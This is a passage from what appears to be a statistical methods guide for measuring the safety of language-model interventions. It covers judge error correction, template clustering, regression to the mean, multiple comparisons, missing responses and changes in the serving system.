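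That sample has to include responses from both arms, and the team has to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. If the team used A's error rates for both, B's corrected rate would be 0.11/0.85 = 13%, and the false gap would grow from 6 to 7 points. If it pooled the two arms, the average sensitivity would be 0.75 and the corrected rates would be 24% for A and 16% for B, an even larger gap. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge behaves the same way on the sample and on the responses under test, and that assumption would be false whether the team used A's rates or pooled ones.

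The correction also adds uncertainty. For one arm, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

where *p* is the measured rate on *n* responses, *θ* the corrected rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ other responses as safe and *m*₁ as unsafe. The second and third terms come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and the division enlarges everything when the judge is poor.

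Suppose each arm has 60 judged responses and 30 others that humans labeled, 24 as safe and 6 as unsafe. The table treats the arms as separate samples.

| Method | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 7.1 points, with a false gap of 6 |
| Judge's labels, corrected | 15.3 points |
| The 30 human labels per arm alone | 10.3 points |
| Human labels on all 60 responses per arm | 7.3 points |

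Here the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the human labels used for the correction. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, when 20% of responses are unsafe, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 89% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone, even if the judge can label unlimited responses. They placed seven judges on this scale using human votes on chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough.

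For 60 prompts under two interventions, the best remedy is therefore for people to label all 120 responses in shuffled order, without knowing which intervention produced each one. Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these distort estimates of a judge's error rates and add uncertainty. Having two people label each response independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce these errors.

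When there are too many responses for people to label, Arawjo recommends drawing at least 30 at random from each arm, using the same prompts in both arms if the design is paired. If the team adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing these labels, the judge will fit them unusually well and its errors will seem smaller than they are. In the example, though, a random sample of 30 responses would contain only about six unsafe ones. The judge would catch about five in arm A and four in arm B, and these counts are far too small to show that its sensitivity differs between the arms.

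Judge errors matter more when the estimand allows several attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it would count 39.5% of prompts as unsafe after 50 attempts each, even if every response was safe. A judge accurate enough for one response per prompt may be unusable for such a test.

### Prompts written from the same template

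Teams often fill a test set by writing a few templates and changing the details, but prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* prompts each, and two prompts from the same template have scores with correlation ρ, the prompts carry as much information about a wider population as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

unrelated prompts. With 60 prompts from 12 templates and a correlation of 0.4, this is 60/2.6, or about 23. The true standard error is 1.6 times the one from the ordinary formula.

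Adding new templates increases the effective sample size much more than writing more variants of existing ones. With 12 templates and a correlation of 0.4 between variants of the same template, the effective sample size can never exceed 12/0.4 = 30, even with a thousand variants of each. Public sets can also contain prompts that are too similar. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

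A clustered standard error accounts for related prompts. Miller compares clustered and ordinary standard errors for individual models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the ordinary one on one reading test, 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages, and 3.05 times as large on another reading test with several questions per passage. On that last test, the questions provided only about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would.

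In a paired design, the effective sample size depends on how correlated the differences (B's score minus A's) are among prompts from the same template. If a template is equally hard for both interventions, pairing removes that shared difficulty. The unsafe rates within one arm could therefore have a correlation of 0.4 while the differences have a correlation of only 0.05, in which case 60 prompts would give as much information as 50 independent ones. The differences are highly correlated when an intervention works on some templates and not on others, as a filter might if it recognises one phrase.

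To calculate the clustered standard error of a paired difference:

1. Subtract the average difference from each prompt's difference.
2. Add up the results within each template.
3. Square these totals and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

In the paired data set used earlier, 10 of the 60 prompts drew an unsafe response only under B and 3 only under A. Suppose the prompts came from 12 templates of five, with all ten B-only failures from two templates and the three A-only failures from three others. Failures from the same template may share a cause, so the ten B-only failures are closer to two independent pieces of evidence against B than to ten. When the standard error accounts for this grouping, it rises from 5.9 to 11.7 points, the same size as the estimated difference, and the p-value rises from 0.047 to about 0.32.

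Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few templates, because they are estimated from only one total per template. If the totals are roughly normal and the templates are equal in size, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives false positives about 9% of the time with 12 templates and 15% with five. The correction is to multiply the standard error by √(*G*/(*G* − 1)), where *G* is the number of templates, and take the threshold from a t-distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom (2.20 for 12 templates).

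A sign-flip test on the template totals avoids the approximation. In the example, five templates have a non-zero total (+5, +5, −1, −1 and −1). Of the 32 combinations of signs, 16 give an overall total at least as far from zero as the observed 7, so the p-value is 0.50. With five or fewer non-zero totals, this test cannot reach the 5% level.

### Prompts kept because they failed before

Developers often build a test set from prompts that once drew an unsafe response from the unmodified model. Suppose a team tries 300 prompts, each with a 20% chance of an unsafe response, and keeps the 60 or so that fail. The recorded unsafe rate is 100%. If the team then adds an intervention that has no effect and reruns the set, the rate falls to about 20%, an apparent improvement of 80 points.

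Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The team selected prompts on a result that was partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to a rerun. If prompts vary in difficulty, with an average unsafe probability *p* and a variance *V*, the expected rate on a rerun is *p* + *V*/*p*. In the first example this is 53%, the same as in the earlier case of prompts screened on A. Keeping only prompts that failed three times in a row raises the expected rate to 60%, so stricter screening reduces the problem but does not remove it.

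A baseline rate of exactly 100% is an obvious warning sign. The team can correct this by collecting new baseline responses to the selected prompts alongside the responses under the intervention. In the example, both rates would then be about 20%. If the team tests two interventions and used neither in the screening, it can compare them fairly with each other, although both will seem to do far better than the old baseline.

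If a team tests an intervention only on prompts that the unmodified model failed, it will miss new failures on other prompts, even if it collects fresh responses. Suppose the unmodified model always fails on 60 of the 300 prompts, and an intervention fixes all of these but makes the model always fail on 60 others. The unsafe rate across all 300 prompts stays at 20%, but the rate on the original 60 falls from 100% to zero. The team could find the new failures by also testing a random sample of the prompts that the unmodified model handled safely.

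### Many comparisons and repeated looks

If a team tests ten useless interventions against a baseline at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance is somewhat lower if all ten share the same baseline responses, but it rises quickly when the team also breaks the results down by category of harm. Ten interventions in six categories make 60 tests, which raises the chance to about 95% if the tests are independent.

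The Holm correction keeps this chance at or below 5%, however the tests are related. The analyst sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*k*, the second with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Everything before that point is significant. For five comparisons:

| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Significant |
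| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not significant, stop |
| 0.030 | – | Not significant |
| 0.400 | – | Not significant |

Without the correction, four of the five would have counted as findings.

Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005, and keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more prompts. The exact McNemar test then needs at least nine discordant prompts instead of six, even when all of them point in the same direction.

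When a team compares every pair of interventions, Arawjo recommends less conservative methods. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between the comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C). The Romano–Wolf procedure uses the correlations between the comparisons, but Arawjo advises against it with fewer than 30 test items.

No correction can make up for too little data. Arawjo compared eight system prompts for a small model that classified support tickets. In random draws of 20 tickets, the highest-scoring system prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. Intervals corrected for the 28 pairwise comparisons ruled out the worst system prompt in 3% of these draws and in 97% of draws of 80 tickets.

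Checking the results repeatedly during a run also raises the false positive rate. If a team tests for a difference after each 20% of its prompts and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, it will find a difference between equally effective interventions about 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced tests, the figure is about 19%. A sample size that looks arbitrary, such as 43 prompts, can be a sign that the team stopped this way.

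Sequential tests allow early stopping by setting stricter thresholds. The table gives two classic sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks at the data. Both sets have an overall false positive rate of 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early, while O'Brien and Fleming's leave the final test almost as powerful as it would be without earlier looks at the data. Both rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when the two interventions produce different outcomes on only a few prompts.

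For small paired comparisons, an exact alternative lets the team look after every prompt. If *k* of *d* discordant prompts count against B, the team calculates

2^*d* / ((*d* + 1) × C(*d*, *k*))

and may stop once this reaches 20. If the interventions are equally safe on every prompt, the chance that it ever does so is at most 5%. Eight discordant prompts in a row against B give 28, which is enough. The 10–3 split in the paired data set gives only 2, so a team that had been watching the results as they came in would have little evidence against B.

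With 60 prompts, it is usually simpler to fix the number of prompts in advance and look at the results once. Besides the choices about difficulty, the written plan should list every comparison the team will make, the version of the judge and the rule for missing responses. With two judges, two definitions of "unsafe" and two ways to treat missing responses, the team could already analyze the same data in eight ways and choose among the results.

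### Missing and cut-off responses

Some calls to a model return an error, an empty response or text that stops at the length limit. If this happens more often in one arm, or mainly on hard prompts, how the team counts these cases can decide the result.

Suppose intervention A gives unsafe responses to 12 of 60 prompts (20%). Intervention B, run on the same prompts, gives 6 unsafe responses to 50 of them (12%), and its other 10 calls fail. B's rate over all 60 prompts could be anywhere from 10% to 27%, depending on what the missing responses would have been, so the data do not show which intervention is safer. If 6 of A's unsafe responses were to the 10 prompts missing under B, A's rate on the remaining 50 is also 12%, and B's apparent advantage disappears.

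How to count a failed call depends on why it failed. If B is a filter that blocks a response and returns an error, the error is part of what B does, so it should count as a safe response if the request was harmful and as a refusal if it was harmless. If the network failed, the team should retry the call, using the same retry rule in both arms, and drop the prompt from both if it still gets no response.

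Test software that automatically retries failed calls can treat a safety filter's block as a network error. Suppose the filter blocks a prompt's unsafe response 80% of the time. If the software tries up to five times, an unsafe response gets through on 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% of such prompts. An intervention that refuses in words would be tried only once. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording every failed call, retry and output that nobody could interpret, which would reveal this mistake.

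A limit on response length can make an intervention look safer than it is. If intervention B's responses begin with long warnings and the limit cuts off half of the unsafe ones before the dangerous part, a true unsafe rate of 20% is measured as 10%. Comparing how many responses reach the limit in each arm reveals the problem, and raising the limit for both arms usually fixes it.

The judge can also fail to respond, because language models sometimes refuse to assess harmful text. For this reason, Mu ran five of the six judges on an "uncensored" model, which seldom refuses. If a judge refuses to label half of all unsafe responses and the team drops those responses, true unsafe rates of 20% and 40% appear as 11% and 25%. People should label the responses that the judge refuses to label.

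### Changes in the serving system

The company that hosts a model can update it, change its filters or alter its default settings without telling users. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly for this reason, and partly because submitting harmful requests often led to suspended accounts. A suspension during a test can force a team to run part of one arm days later.

Suppose a team runs all of A's prompts on Monday and all of B's on Wednesday, and on Tuesday the provider improves its filter. The update lowers the unsafe rate from 20% to 12% under both interventions, so B appears 8 points safer than A even on identical prompts. Running A again on Thursday could reveal the change, but with 60 prompts, random variation in the responses could easily hide an 8-point shift.

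Interleaving the runs prevents most of this error. The team puts all 120 calls in one list, keeps the two calls for each prompt next to each other, and randomises both the order of the prompts and which intervention goes first. If the model is updated halfway through, the change affects half of each arm, and both rates come out at 16%. The judge may also run on a hosted model, so the team should save all the responses and have them judged in one shuffled batch. Recording the time and model version of every call lets the team compare results before and after a known update.

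Interleaving does not help if the arms run on different systems throughout. For example, a team may compare a system prompt on a provider's hosted model with a fine-tune that it runs on its own computers, perhaps with less precise arithmetic and without the provider's filters. The best solution is to serve both interventions from the same system. If that is impossible, the team can run the unmodified model on both systems to estimate roughly how much of the difference comes from the systems.
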